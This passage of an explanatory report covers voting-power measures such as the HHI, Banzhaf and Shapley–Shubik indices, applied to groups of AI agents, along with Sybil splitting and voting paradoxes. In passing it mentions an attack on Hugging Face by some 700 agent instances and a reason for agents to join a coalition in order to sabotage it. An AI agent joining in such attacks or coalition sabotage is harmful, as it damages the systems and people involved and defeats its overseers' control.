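The paper then shows that a measure is Sybil-proof exactly when it depends only on the total. Any list with total *T* could come from one actor that holds *T* and has split it up, so a Sybil-proof measure must give the list the same value as that one actor. Conversely, any measure that depends only on the total is Sybil-proof, because splitting never changes the total. Influence shares always add up to 1, so every Sybil-proof measure gives the same value to every population and cannot measure how concentrated influence is.

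This holds only for splits that leave the total unchanged, and real Sybil identities can increase it. Moltbook agents could vote on posts, so an owner gained votes by registering more agents. Suppose two owners have one agent each, and one of them registers eight more. If all agents have equal influence, the HHI by owner rises from 0.5 to 0.82, but the HHI by agent falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though influence has become more concentrated. Counting each agent separately hides the power that comes from deploying many agents, which *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) treats as a distinct source of power, alongside access to agents and their quality.

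### What can still be measured

The impossibility result applies to measures that use only the list of scores. An analyst with some information about who is behind the identities can do better.

Even a limit on the number of accounts per actor is useful. If no actor has more than *k* accounts, the HHI by actor is at most *k* times the HHI by account, because the square of a sum of *k* numbers is at most *k* times the sum of their squares. For example, if the HHI by account is 0.01 and each actor has at most five accounts, the HHI by actor is between 0.01 and 0.05, so the effective number of actors is between 20 and 100. The limit must hold for every actor, so an average such as Moltbook's 88 agents per owner is not enough. Yaish and colleagues suggest studying robustness to a bounded number of Sybil identities, but note that the numbers such methods need are hard to estimate in practice.

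Partial identity checks can greatly narrow the range of possible HHI values. Suppose ten verified owners each have 9% of the influence, and many tiny unverified accounts share the other 10%. If the tiny accounts are all independent, the HHI is about 0.081. In the worst case, they all belong to one of the ten owners, who then has 19%, and the HHI is 0.109. Checking the largest accounts is therefore enough when the unchecked ones together have little influence.

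Some checks use clues in the records, such as matching timing or names in sequence like "MoltBot_1" and "MoltBot_2". These clues are unreliable because the patterns can change. Li found that near-simultaneous batches of comments soon replaced the 12-second gaps. Registering owners in advance is more reliable. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate, so an analyst could add up influence by certificate and then by owner. One person could own several A-corps, but the registry would show it. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

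When one company runs all the agents, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, ownership is clear, but it makes sense to report concentration by several units, since any single figure would mislead a reader who took it for the whole picture. If the roughly 700 attackers had equal influence, the HHI was about 0.0014 by instance, about 0.9 by model (copies of one model made up 95% of the attackers), and 1 by owner.

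### Splitting a weighted vote

Splitting also distorts scores of voting power. In a weighted vote, a proposal passes when the total weight of the votes in favour reaches a quota. An agent's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all orderings of the agents in which adding its weight to the weights of those before it brings the total from below the quota to at least the quota.

Suppose two agents have weight 2 each and the quota is 4. Both must agree, so whichever comes second in an ordering completes the winning group, and each has an index of 1/2. If the owner of one agent replaces it with two agents of weight 1, all three agents must agree. The last in each ordering completes the group, so each has an index of 1/3, and the owner's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

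With weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a quota of 3, splitting has the opposite effect. The large agent brings the group to the quota whenever it joins second or third, so its index is 2/3. Splitting it in two leaves four equal agents, any three of which can pass a proposal. Each has an index of 1/4, so the owner's total falls to 1/2.

If the owner always makes its two agents vote alike, the split doesn't change its real influence. In the vote with a quota of 4, it can block everything both before and after the split. Its score changes only because the calculation allows the two agents to act separately. An analyst who knows that both agents have the same owner should therefore merge them before calculating the scores. In that vote, merging first gives two shares of 1/2 and an HHI of 0.5, while adding up the separate agents' scores incorrectly gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3 and an HHI of 0.56. The order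 makes no difference for message counts.

An owner can profit from the distortion if rewards depend on the index. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) shows that splitting one of *n* agents into two multiplies its owner's Shapley–Shubik total by at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1). That is 4/3 for two agents, as in the example, and just under 2 for a large group. The possible loss is much larger, since a bad split can divide the total by (*n* + 1)/2, or about 50 in a group of 100.

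Splitting an agent into more identities does not always give its owner more influence. With two agents of weight 5 and a quota of 6, splitting one into two raises its owner's total from 1/2 to 2/3, but splitting it into five agents of weight 1 lowers the total to 1/6. The effect of a split also depends on the index. With weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5, splitting the largest agent lowers its owner's Shapley–Shubik total from 0.40 to 0.33. The same split raises the owner's total from 0.29 to 0.33 on the normalised Banzhaf index, which counts the groups each agent can tip from losing to winning.

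Finding a profitable split is hard in theory. Aziz and colleagues proved that even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard for both indices, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, Rey and Rothe (2013) proved a stronger result for the Shapley–Shubik index and for the absolute Banzhaf index, which doesn't rescale scores to add up to 1. They showed that, for a fixed number of false identities, the problem is complete for PP, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is far larger.

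This gives little protection in practice, because the hard cases involve very large weights. Aziz and colleagues generated random votes with 5 to 24 agents and weights averaging 200, then tried every way of splitting an agent into two whole-number weights and estimated the result by sampling. They found a profitable split in more than 95.5% of the votes under the Shapley–Shubik index and more than 92.5% under the normalised Banzhaf index. However, most splits lowered the owner's total, so an owner that split an agent without calculating the result first would usually lose influence.

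## Calculating voting power: the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices

### Why votes are not power

Splitting an agent can change its voting power because votes affect power only by determining which groups can reach the quota. Suppose agents X, Y and Z have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Three groups can pass it.

| Agents in favour | Votes | Decisive agents |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 99 | X and Y |
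| X and Z | 51 | X and Z |
| X, Y and Z | 100 | X |

An agent is *decisive* if switching its vote would change the outcome while the other votes stay fixed. Y and Z together have only 50 votes, so nothing passes without X. But X also needs either Y or Z, and Z's single vote is as useful as Y's 49.

The *absolute Banzhaf index* is the probability that an agent is decisive when all the others vote by tossing fair coins. For each agent, the other two can vote in four equally likely ways. X is decisive in three of them, unless Y and Z both vote no, so its index is 3/4. Y is decisive only when X votes yes and Z votes no, and Z only when X votes yes and Y votes no, so each has an index of 1/4. Dividing the three indices by their sum, 5/4, gives the *normalised Banzhaf index*, which is 3/5 for X and 1/5 each for Y and Z.

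An agent's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the probability that it brings the total up to the quota when the agents join in a random order. X does so whenever it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orderings. Y does so only in the order X, Y, Z, and Z only in the order X, Z, Y. The indices are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

| Shares | X | Y | Z | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
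| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The three HHIs are close only by coincidence. Y and Z have the same power, although their vote shares make Y look almost as strong as X and Z look negligible. The votes in the software team have the same structure, so A has half the votes but 60% of the voting power on the Banzhaf index and 67% on the Shapley–Shubik index.

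In other cases the HHI of the votes is badly wrong. Suppose one agent has 51 votes and 49 agents have one vote each, with a simple majority needed. The HHI of the votes is 0.51² + 49 × 0.01² = 0.265, which gives an effective number of nearly four agents. But the large agent decides everything, so both indices give it 1 and the others 0, and the HHI of voting power is 1. The HHI of the votes can also overstate concentration. If three agents have 49, 49 and 2 votes and the quota is 51, any two can pass a proposal. All three therefore have equal power, and the HHI of voting power is 0.33, compared with 0.48 for the votes.

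### The formulas and the probabilities behind them

For a group of *n* agents, the formulas are

absolute Banzhaf index of *i* = (number of ways the others can vote that make *i* decisive) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

normalised Banzhaf index of *i* = absolute index of *i* ÷ (sum of all absolute indices)

Shapley–Shubik index of *i* = sum of *s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*!

The last sum runs over every group that loses without *i* and wins with it, and *s* is the size of the group before *i* joins. The agents have *n*! possible orderings. The *s* members of the group can come before *i* in *s*! orders, and the remaining agents can come after it in (*n* − *s* − 1)! orders. For X, the groups are Y alone, Z alone, and Y with Z, which contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

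The Shapley–Shubik index is also a probability of being decisive, under a different assumption about how agents vote. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, credit this result to Philip Straffin, who published it in 1977. Draw a number *p* at random between 0 and 1, then let every agent vote yes with probability *p*. The chance that a particular group of *s* agents votes yes and the other *n* − *s* − 1 vote no is

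∫₀¹ *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ d*p* = *s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*!

which is exactly the term in the formula. So the Banzhaf index assumes independent fair coins, and the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that all the agents share a random leaning towards yes or no.

The two indices can differ greatly. Suppose one agent has 400 votes, 600 agents have one vote each, and the quota is 501. The large agent is decisive if between 101 and 500 of the small agents vote yes. If each small agent votes by flipping a fair coin, the number of yes votes will be close to 300, so the large agent's Banzhaf index is practically 1. If the small agents instead all vote yes with the same probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every number of yes votes from 0 to 600 is equally likely, so the large agent's Shapley–Shubik index is 400/601, or 0.67. The HHI is about 1 using the Banzhaf index and 0.44 using the Shapley–Shubik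 index.

Some evidence from companies favours the Banzhaf index. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund's board, reports Dennis Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's actual influence in bodies with a few large shareholders and many small ones. A lead agent and many small helpers would resemble such a body if they voted. It is unclear whether the finding carries over to AI agents, because shareholders may stay away or vote independently in ways that agents do not.

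Felsenthal and Machover object that Straffin's assumption makes the voters behave like clones, so the result no longer reflects the voting rule alone. This objection is weaker when the voters are copies of one model, though their shared probability of voting yes may not be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

### Influence over the outcome or a share of a prize

The two indices come from different ideas of power. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, defined voting power by the chance that an individual's vote is decisive. He had the new United Nations in mind, and his work was soon largely forgotten. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, which applied a formula from game theory to bodies such as the US Congress. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of Penrose's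 approach in 1965 while criticising weighted voting in legislatures. James Coleman, a sociologist, reached similar measures in 1971, apparently without knowing Banzhaf's work.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that this history left the field confused about what it was measuring. Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman wanted to know how likely a voter was to affect the outcome. Shapley and Shubik's formula came from games in which the winners divide a fixed prize, and it gives each player's expected share. Shapley justified using it for votes by saying that "the acquisition of power is the payoff". Coleman replied that most votes have no prize to divide. A committee passes a bill or rejects it, and the result affects everyone, including those who voted against it.

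Most votes among AI agents also do not divide a prize among the winners. When agents vote on whether to publish a piece of software, those in favour do not receive shares of the release, and any harm may fall on people who had no vote. The absolute Banzhaf index has the clearer meaning for such decisions. A prize is a better description of what is at stake when agents form a coalition to win a contract and then split the fee. Even then, the Shapley–Shubik index is only a rough guide to the split. Felsenthal and Machover find every known model of bargaining among more than two players unconvincing in at least some cases.

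Shares of a prize must add up to the whole prize, but influence has no fixed total, so a single rule change can increase or decrease every agent's influence at once.

### What normalising hides

Suppose a proposal passes only if three agents all vote yes. Each agent is decisive only when the other two vote yes, so its absolute Banzhaf index is 1/4 and its share is 1/3. If a fourth agent gets a vote and the quota stays at three, each original agent is decisive when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which has a probability of 3/8. Its absolute power rises by half, while its share falls to 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover use this example to warn against the common mistake of reading a smaller share as less power, which they admit to having made themselves.

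Normalising also makes very different rules look the same. In any group where all agents have equal votes, all have equal shares, whatever the quota. But if the quota is high the group may hardly ever pass anything. Coleman measured this with *the power of a collectivity to act*, the fraction of all 2ⁿ ways of voting in which the proposal passes. Call this fraction *A*. He also split each member's power into two parts:

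power to prevent action = absolute Banzhaf index ÷ 2*A*

power to initiate action = absolute Banzhaf index ÷ 2(1 − *A*)

The power to prevent action is the probability that an agent is decisive, given that the proposal passes. In half of the cases where the agent is decisive, it votes yes and the proposal passes, so this probability is half the index divided by *A*. The power to initiate action is the probability that an agent is decisive, given that the proposal fails.

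Here are the figures for five agents with one vote each.

| Votes needed | Each agent's share | Power to act | Absolute Banzhaf index | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.03 |

The HHI is 0.2 in every row, and so is each agent's Shapley–Shubik index. Rescaling either of Coleman's two measures to add up to 1 also gives each agent 0.2. But under unanimity, every agent can block any proposal, and only one proposal in 32 passes if votes are random.

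Requiring unanimity is sensible for deleting a database, since one careful agent can prevent the deletion, but bad for halting a runaway process, since one faulty agent can keep it going.

An early version of Coleman's paper, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968), found that the voting rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it made this worse. The Council originally had 11 members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution, including those of all five permanent members. Only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes met this requirement, so the Council's power to act was 2.8%. After the Council grew to 15 members and the requirement rose to nine votes, its power to act fell to 2.6%. These figures count every abstention as a no, but a permanent member can abstain without blocking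 a resolution, so a model with only yes and no votes does not represent the Council accurately.

### How power changes with the size of the group

In a majority vote among *n* equal agents, with *n* odd, an agent is decisive when the others split evenly. Let *m* be half the number of other agents, so *n* = 2*m* + 1. The probability of an even split is

(2*m*)! ÷ (*m*! × *m*! × 2²ᵐ)

Stirling's formula approximates *k*! by √(2π*k*) × (*k*/e)ᵏ. Putting this in for both factorials cancels everything except 1/√(π*m*). In a large group *m* is about *n*/2, which gives Penrose's approximation:

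absolute Banzhaf index ≈ √(2 ÷ (π*n*))

For nine agents, the exact index is 70/256, or 0.273, and the approximation gives 0.266. For 1,200 agents, the number on the message board in July, the approximation gives 0.023, although each agent's share is 0.0008. When a group becomes four times as large, each agent's share falls to a quarter, but its chance of being decisive falls only by half. The sum of the indices therefore grows, from about 2.5 for nine agents to about 28 for 1,200.

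Penrose also showed that if every agent votes by flipping a fair coin, an agent's chance of being on the winning side is ½ plus half its absolute index. This chance is 64% for one of nine agents and 51% for one of 1,200. We cannot infer an agent's index from how often it is on the winning side in real voting records, because agents that always agree will all be on the winning side every time.

The square root matters when teams vote through representatives. Suppose teams of 100 and 400 agents each instruct one representative by majority vote. A member of the larger team is half as likely to sway its representative. For members of both teams to have equal power over the final decision, the larger team's representative needs twice the other's voting power, rather than four times.

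Votes are sometimes a good guide to power. Penrose argued that as a group grows while its existing members keep their votes, the ratio between two members' powers approaches the ratio between their votes, but his proof was faulty and the result needs extra conditions. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* proves it for some special cases and conjectures that it holds much more widely. Power can be nearly proportional to votes even in a moderately sized group. Luther Martin, a delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, feared that the large states would have too much power if each state's representatives voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover checked his case, in which 13 states had between 1 and 10 of the 65 seats, and found that voting power would have been almost exactly proportional to seats. The approximation fails when one agent is large compared with the rest, which is when concentration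 matters most.

### Computing the indices

A computer can check every possible combination of votes for up to about 20 agents. Twenty agents have about a million combinations, and each additional agent doubles the number, so 40 agents have about a trillion.

When the votes are whole numbers, dynamic programming is much faster. To find one agent's index, the program keeps a table whose entry *w* is the number of groups of other agents with exactly *w* votes in total. It starts with a 1 in entry 0, for the empty group. For each other agent, with *a* votes, it adds entry *w* − *a* to entry *w*, working from the largest *w* down so that it counts no agent twice. The agent is decisive for every total from the quota minus its own votes up to the quota minus 1. For X, that range is 1 to 50. The possible totals of Y and Z are 0, 1, 49 and 50, so X is decisive for three of the four groups.

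For 100 agents with 1,000 votes in total, this takes about 100,000 additions per agent. The Shapley–Shubik index also requires tracking each group's size, which makes the table up to 100 times larger but still manageable. Decimal weights such as 0.35 also work if all the weights and the quota are first multiplied by 100 to make them whole numbers. The method becomes slow only when the weights need many digits. No known algorithm is fast for all weights, because the general problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

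A program can instead estimate the index by Monte Carlo simulation. It tosses a coin to set each other agent's vote, checks whether the agent being measured is decisive, and repeats this *N* times. If the true index is *b*, the standard error of the estimate is √(*b*(1 − *b*) ÷ *N*). With 10,000 samples and an index of 0.27, this is about 0.004, so the estimate will usually be within 0.01 of the true value. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

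Small indices are harder to estimate. If the true index is 0.0005, the standard error with 10,000 samples is 0.0002, nearly half of the index. An agent that is never decisive in 10,000 samples may have no power, or it may have an index of up to about 0.0003, so a thousand such agents could together hold a good part of the total.

Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *InfluenceNet*, trained neural networks to predict both indices for groups of 10, 20 and 50 agents. In these groups, a set of rules awards points to any coalition that includes certain agents and excludes others, rather than using weighted votes. The networks were trained on 200,000 examples per dataset, and the correct answers were estimated from 10,000 random samples. The average errors were small, but they grew when a network was applied to groups of a different size from those it had trained on. Many of the indices were also very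 low, so a small average error may still be large compared with the index. The exact method is already fast for an ordinary weighted vote, so there seems little reason to use a network there. A network could be useful for someone who needs rough figures for a huge number of complicated rules.

### More than two options

Agents often choose among several answers rather than voting yes or no, which makes decisiveness harder to define. If four agents split evenly between two answers, a fifth can choose which of them wins but cannot make a third answer win. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) defines an agent's "menu" as the set of outcomes it can bring about while the other agents' choices stay fixed. In a yes–no vote, an agent is decisive exactly when its menu contains both outcomes. With more options, the size of the menu can serve as a score. However, the paper's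 theory covers only rules under which no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, which excludes choosing the most popular of three or more answers.

For questions with a known correct answer, Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, instead score each AI model by how much its vote raises the chance that the group answers correctly, averaged over every group the other models could form. The most popular answer wins, and a random draw settles ties. Suppose nine models choose between two answers and six of them are right. Each correct model has a Banzhaf score of 85/512, or 0.17, and each incorrect one has −83/512, or −0.16. No single model could have changed the result of the full vote, since one switch would still leave a majority of five to four.

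These scores measure how much each model helps, not how much power it has. A model that is always wrong can have a lot of influence but a negative score. Negative scores also cannot serve as influence shares, so an HHI calculated from them would be meaningless.

When models vote between two options, Sarpe and colleagues have a direct formula for both indices. With more options, their algorithms are still exact, and the computing time grows in proportion to the number of models for the Banzhaf score and to the cube of that number for the Shapley score. They tested the method on 22 wordings of a prompt for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, counting each wording's prediction as one vote on what an image showed. Keeping the wordings with the highest scores worked at least as well as keeping the most accurate ones, and the best groups had at most 17 of the 22. The method requires every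 model to have an equal vote, and Sarpe and colleagues describe extending it to weighted votes as difficult.

An agent may crash or run out of time before it votes. A missing vote has the same effect as a no if the rule requires a fixed number of yes votes, but if the rule requires a majority of the votes cast, it lowers the number of yes votes needed. The standard indices do not account for this, so researchers have developed versions that treat abstention as a third choice.

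### Delegated votes

In liquid democracy, an agent can either vote or pass its vote to another agent, which can pass it on again. The ordinary indices assign power only to the agents that vote directly. Zhang and Grossi (2020) argue in *Power in Liquid Democracy* that this ignores the delegators, which could withhold their support. They propose a *delegative Banzhaf index*, in which an agent's vote counts towards a group only if the group also contains every agent along the chain from that agent to the one that finally votes.

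In their example, four agents have one vote each and the quota is three. If agents 1, 2 and 3 all delegate directly to agent 4, then agent 4 has an index of 1/2 and the others have 1/4 each. If agent 1 delegates to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4, then agents 2, 3 and 4 have 1/4 each and agent 1 has 0. Agent 4 casts all four votes in both cases, but in the chain it loses three of them if agent 3 withdraws its delegation. The HHI of the delegative index is 0.28 with direct delegation and 0.33 in the chain, while the HHI of the ordinary index is 1 in both cases.

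The better index depends on whether agents can take back the votes they delegate. The ordinary index is right if delegation is final, because agent 4 then decides alone. If the others can see what agent 4 plans and take their votes back in time, the delegative index is more accurate.

Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert (2023), in *Measuring a Priori Voting Power*, measure how much power agents have before anyone knows who will delegate to whom. In one example, 13 agents vote by simple majority. One has three votes, two have two votes each, and ten have one each. Each agent delegates with some probability, choosing at random among the agents it may delegate to, and otherwise votes by tossing a coin. An agent's score is the probability that it would be decisive if it voted directly.

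| Arrangement | Agent with 3 votes | Lowest score | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 0.51 | 0.15 | 10.2 |
| 90% chance of delegating, only to three fixed proxies | 0.54 | 0.07 | 6.3 |
| 90% chance of delegating, to anyone | 0.70 | 0.57 | 12.9 |

The effective numbers follow from the scores that Colley and colleagues report. With three fixed proxies, who always vote themselves, delegation concentrates power. A proxy with one vote of its own scores 0.39, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary agent with two votes. When anyone can receive votes, delegation makes the scores nearly equal.

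But these nearly equal scores are misleading. If 90% of 13 agents delegate, on average only one or two vote directly, and they decide for everyone. The scores are nearly equal because almost any agent could be one of them. An effective number of 12.9 is accurate before the agents delegate, but it badly overstates how many of them control any particular vote. After they delegate, it makes more sense to recalculate the indices with the votes each agent then holds.

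Computing these scores exactly is hard when a network limits who can delegate to whom, even if every agent has only a few votes, but simulation still works. In Zhang and Grossi's simulations, where agents choose their delegates partly to gain power, limiting the number of connections between agents lowered the Gini coefficient of voting power.

### Where agents have voting rules

Developers often have several agents answer the same question and take the most common answer. Each agent has one vote, so they all have equal power and the shares are not informative. The absolute index can still help developers choose how many agents to run, if the agents' errors are independent enough for the coin-toss model to make sense.

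The indices are more informative when votes are weighted, as when a panel of AI judges approves or rejects an agent's work. Suppose four judges have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and approval requires more than half of the total weight. Both indices put their shares of power at 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. The second and third judges have equal power, which the developer who set the weights may not have intended.

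The indices do not apply if the judges give scores and the system reports the weighted average. A judge with a weight of 0.4 then raises the result by 0.4 for each point it adds to its score, so its weight is a fair measure of its influence. If the system uses a pass mark to convert the average into a yes or no, judges can be decisive again, but how often depends on how widely their scores vary. A judge that gives nearly everything a 7 will rarely change the outcome, whatever its weight.

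Much of what happens among agents follows no voting rule. PHASEONE gave out assignments that other agents took up or ignored, so there was no quota to reach and there were no winning groups to list. Even where agents did improvise rules, the indices could mislead. An index calculated from the 40-second veto would treat agents that never saw the message as having chosen to consent. In many systems, one lead agent reads the others' reports and decides. Its voting power is 1, even if it nearly always does what the reports recommend.

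Coleman similarly wrote that analysing a legislature's rules is not enough to predict behaviour but is useful for doing so. In the software team, for example, D scores 0 on both indices, although it had the largest causal effect.

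## When voting power indices give perverse answers

An agent that gives away votes should not gain power, and an agent that takes over another's votes should not lose power. Researchers call such principles postulates, and they call an index's violation of one a paradox. Some paradoxes are flaws in the index, while others are facts about voting that only seem wrong.

### Giving votes away

Five agents have 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 8. The largest agent then gives one vote to the second largest, so the votes become 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1.

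Before the gift, the giver is decisive in 9 of the 16 ways the others can vote. These are the eight where the second agent votes yes, and the one where the second agent votes no and all three small agents vote yes. After the gift, a proposal passes exactly when the giver and the second agent both vote yes, so the giver is decisive in 8 of the 16.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Giver's absolute Banzhaf index | 9/16 | 1/2 |
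| Giver's normalised Banzhaf index | 9/19 (0.474) | 1/2 |
| Giver's Shapley–Shubik index | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| HHI of the votes | 0.306 | 0.289 |
| HHI of the normalised Banzhaf indices | 0.368 | 0.500 |

Giving a vote away made the giver less likely to change the outcome, so its influence fell. Its normalised index, which is its share of all the agents' power, rose only because the three small agents lost all their power, cutting the sum of the absolute indices from 19/16 to 1. The paradox is therefore a flaw of the normalised index, or at least of treating a share as an amount of power.

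By contrast, the rise in the HHI of power is correct, because two agents now decide everything, even though the votes are more evenly spread after the gift. The HHI also rises, from 0.40 to 0.50, when power is measured by the Shapley–Shubik index.

Felsenthal and Machover (1995) introduced this donation paradox in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* and called it one of three "crippling" paradoxes. They thought most other voting power paradoxes were paradoxical only in a weak sense, if at all.

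The absolute index can never show the donation paradox. A gift lowers the total of groups with only the giver, raises the total of groups with only the receiver, and doesn't change the total of groups with both. So whenever the giver is decisive after the gift, it would also have been decisive before it. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) prove in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes* that this holds whatever the probabilities of the different combinations of votes, so the result also covers the Shapley–Shubik index.

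### Absorbing another agent

Suppose seven agents have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and the quota is 11. If the largest agent absorbs one of the small ones, it has 7 votes. Its absolute Banzhaf index rises from 33/64 (0.516) to 17/32 (0.531), but its normalised index falls from 33/69 (0.478) to 17/36 (0.472) despite the extra vote, which is called the bloc paradox.

The cause is again the effect on the other agents. A small agent is decisive only when the largest agent votes yes, the second largest votes no, and all the other small agents vote yes. This is twice as likely with one fewer small agent, so each remaining small agent's index doubles from 1/64 to 1/32. The HHI of the votes rises from 0.26 to 0.30, while the HHI of the normalised indices falls from 0.43 to 0.40.

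Felsenthal and Machover (2000) point out in *Annexations and Alliances* that when one agent takes over another, its new absolute index is the sum of the two old ones, which in this example is 33/64 + 1/64. The annexer's influence can therefore never fall, though its share can if the takeover raises the others' influence enough. The Shapley–Shubik index also rises, as expected, from 0.524 to 0.533.

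Voluntary alliances are harder to judge because the members may still disagree. Suppose three of five equal agents settle each question by a majority among themselves and then vote as one. Under simple majority rule the alliance decides everything, so its absolute index is 1. Each member now has a 1/2 chance of deciding how the alliance votes, and so of deciding the outcome, compared with 0.375 before. The two agents left out fall from 0.375 to 0. Although each member has gained power, the alliance's index is lower than the sum of the three members' separate indices, which was 1.125. Felsenthal and Machover explain that influence, unlike money, does not add up across agents, so comparing an alliance's power with the sum of its members' powers is the wrong test.

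An agent can become less likely to be decisive when another agent starts copying its vote. In an example from Laruelle and Valenciano, three agents vote by simple majority. With probability 9/16, agents 1 and 3 vote yes and agent 2 votes no, and each of the other seven combinations of votes has probability 1/16. Agent 1 is decisive with probability 3/4. If agent 2 starts copying agent 1, the two of them always win, but agent 1's probability of being decisive falls to 1/4.

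The error comes from holding agent 2's vote fixed when agent 1 switches, since a copier would switch too. Success, the probability that the outcome matches an agent's vote, correctly rises, from 7/8 to 1, but it doesn't measure influence.

### Gaining power without gaining votes

Three agents have 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 4 to pass. The third agent has no power, because a proposal passes exactly when both of the others support it. If a fourth agent with one vote joins and the quota stays at 4, either large agent can also pass a proposal with both small ones. The third agent's absolute Banzhaf index then rises from 0 to 1/4, even though its share of the votes falls from 1/5 to 1/6.

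The fall in the quota from 80% of the votes to 67% is only part of the reason. If the quota were raised to 5 to keep it at 80% or more, the third agent would still have an index of 1/8.

Under the European Economic Community's 1958 rules, Luxembourg's vote in the Council of Ministers could never decide whether a proposal from the Commission passed. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A Commission proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote would have been decisive only if the other members' yes votes added up to 11, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes.

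In 1973 Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined. The four largest countries then had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5, Denmark and Ireland 3, and Luxembourg 2, with a quota of 41 out of 58. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, while the quota stayed at about 71% of the total. But Luxembourg was now decisive in 5 of the 256 ways the others could vote, because in those five the others cast exactly 40 votes in favour. This gives Luxembourg an absolute index of 0.020 and a normalised one of 0.016.

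A member can also gain power when some of its votes pass to other members. Holler and Napel discuss an example in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures* in which three voters have 55%, 35% and 10% of the votes and the quota is 70%. The first two voters need each other to win. If the votes change to 50%, 25% and 25%, the first voter has fewer votes but can now win with either of the others. Its absolute Banzhaf index rises from 1/2 to 3/4, its normalised index from 1/2 to 3/5, and its Shapley–Shubik index from 1/2 to 2/3.

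These increases are real effects of voting, not flaws, because an agent's power depends on which partners it can win with. Holler and Napel report that Steven Brams and Paul Affuso, who described the paradox of new members in 1976, also saw it as a real aspect of voting power. Holler and Napel also cite a proof that, in a body of six voters, there is always some redistribution of votes that raises the normalised Banzhaf index of a voter that loses votes. The same holds for the Shapley–Shubik index with seven voters.

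### Quarrels

Early work found that agents could gain power by refusing to cooperate with each other, which should not happen. In the previous section's example, agents X, Y and Z have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and the quota is 51. The usual way to model a quarrel between Y and Z was to strike out any winning group that contained both. That leaves two winning groups, X with Y and X with Z. X is decisive in both, while Y and Z are decisive in one each, so Y and Z's shares of power each rise from 1/5 to 1/4.

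Under the same method, a quarrel can also reduce the power of the parties involved. *Voting power (7)* gives the example of parties with 49, 48 and 3 votes and a quota of 51. All three start with equal power, but if the two largest quarrel, each ends up with half as much power as the smallest.

The method is faulty because it lets an extra yes vote defeat a proposal, which a normal voting rule never does. Once the group of X, Y and Z no longer wins, a proposal that X and Z support passes if Y votes no and fails if Y votes yes. The paradox may therefore come from the odd rule rather than the index.

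*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) uses a definition that avoids this. Two quarrelling agents that vote the same way, whether yes or no, achieve no more than one of them could alone. Y and Z can stop X only by both voting no. If they quarrel, they lose that ability, so X can pass anything alone and their power falls to 0.

With this definition, a quarrel never raises a quarreller's absolute Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik index, but it can raise their normalised Banzhaf index. Among the agents with 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes, a quarrel between the largest agent and a small one leaves the agents with 5 and 3 votes in sole control. The largest agent's normalised index rises from 9/19 to 1/2, as it did when that agent gave away a vote.

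Abizadeh and Vetta prove in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels* that some other kinds of quarrel really do increase a quarreller's power on any proposed measure. This gives an agent a reason to join a coalition in order to sabotage it from within.

### Agents with a veto

A blocker is an agent without which nothing can pass. Felsenthal and Machover proposed that if the smallest winning group has *k* members, a blocker's share of power should be at least 1/*k*. In the group with 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes, the largest agent is a blocker and can win with just the second largest, so its share should be at least 1/2. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 0.55, but its normalised Banzhaf index is only 0.474.

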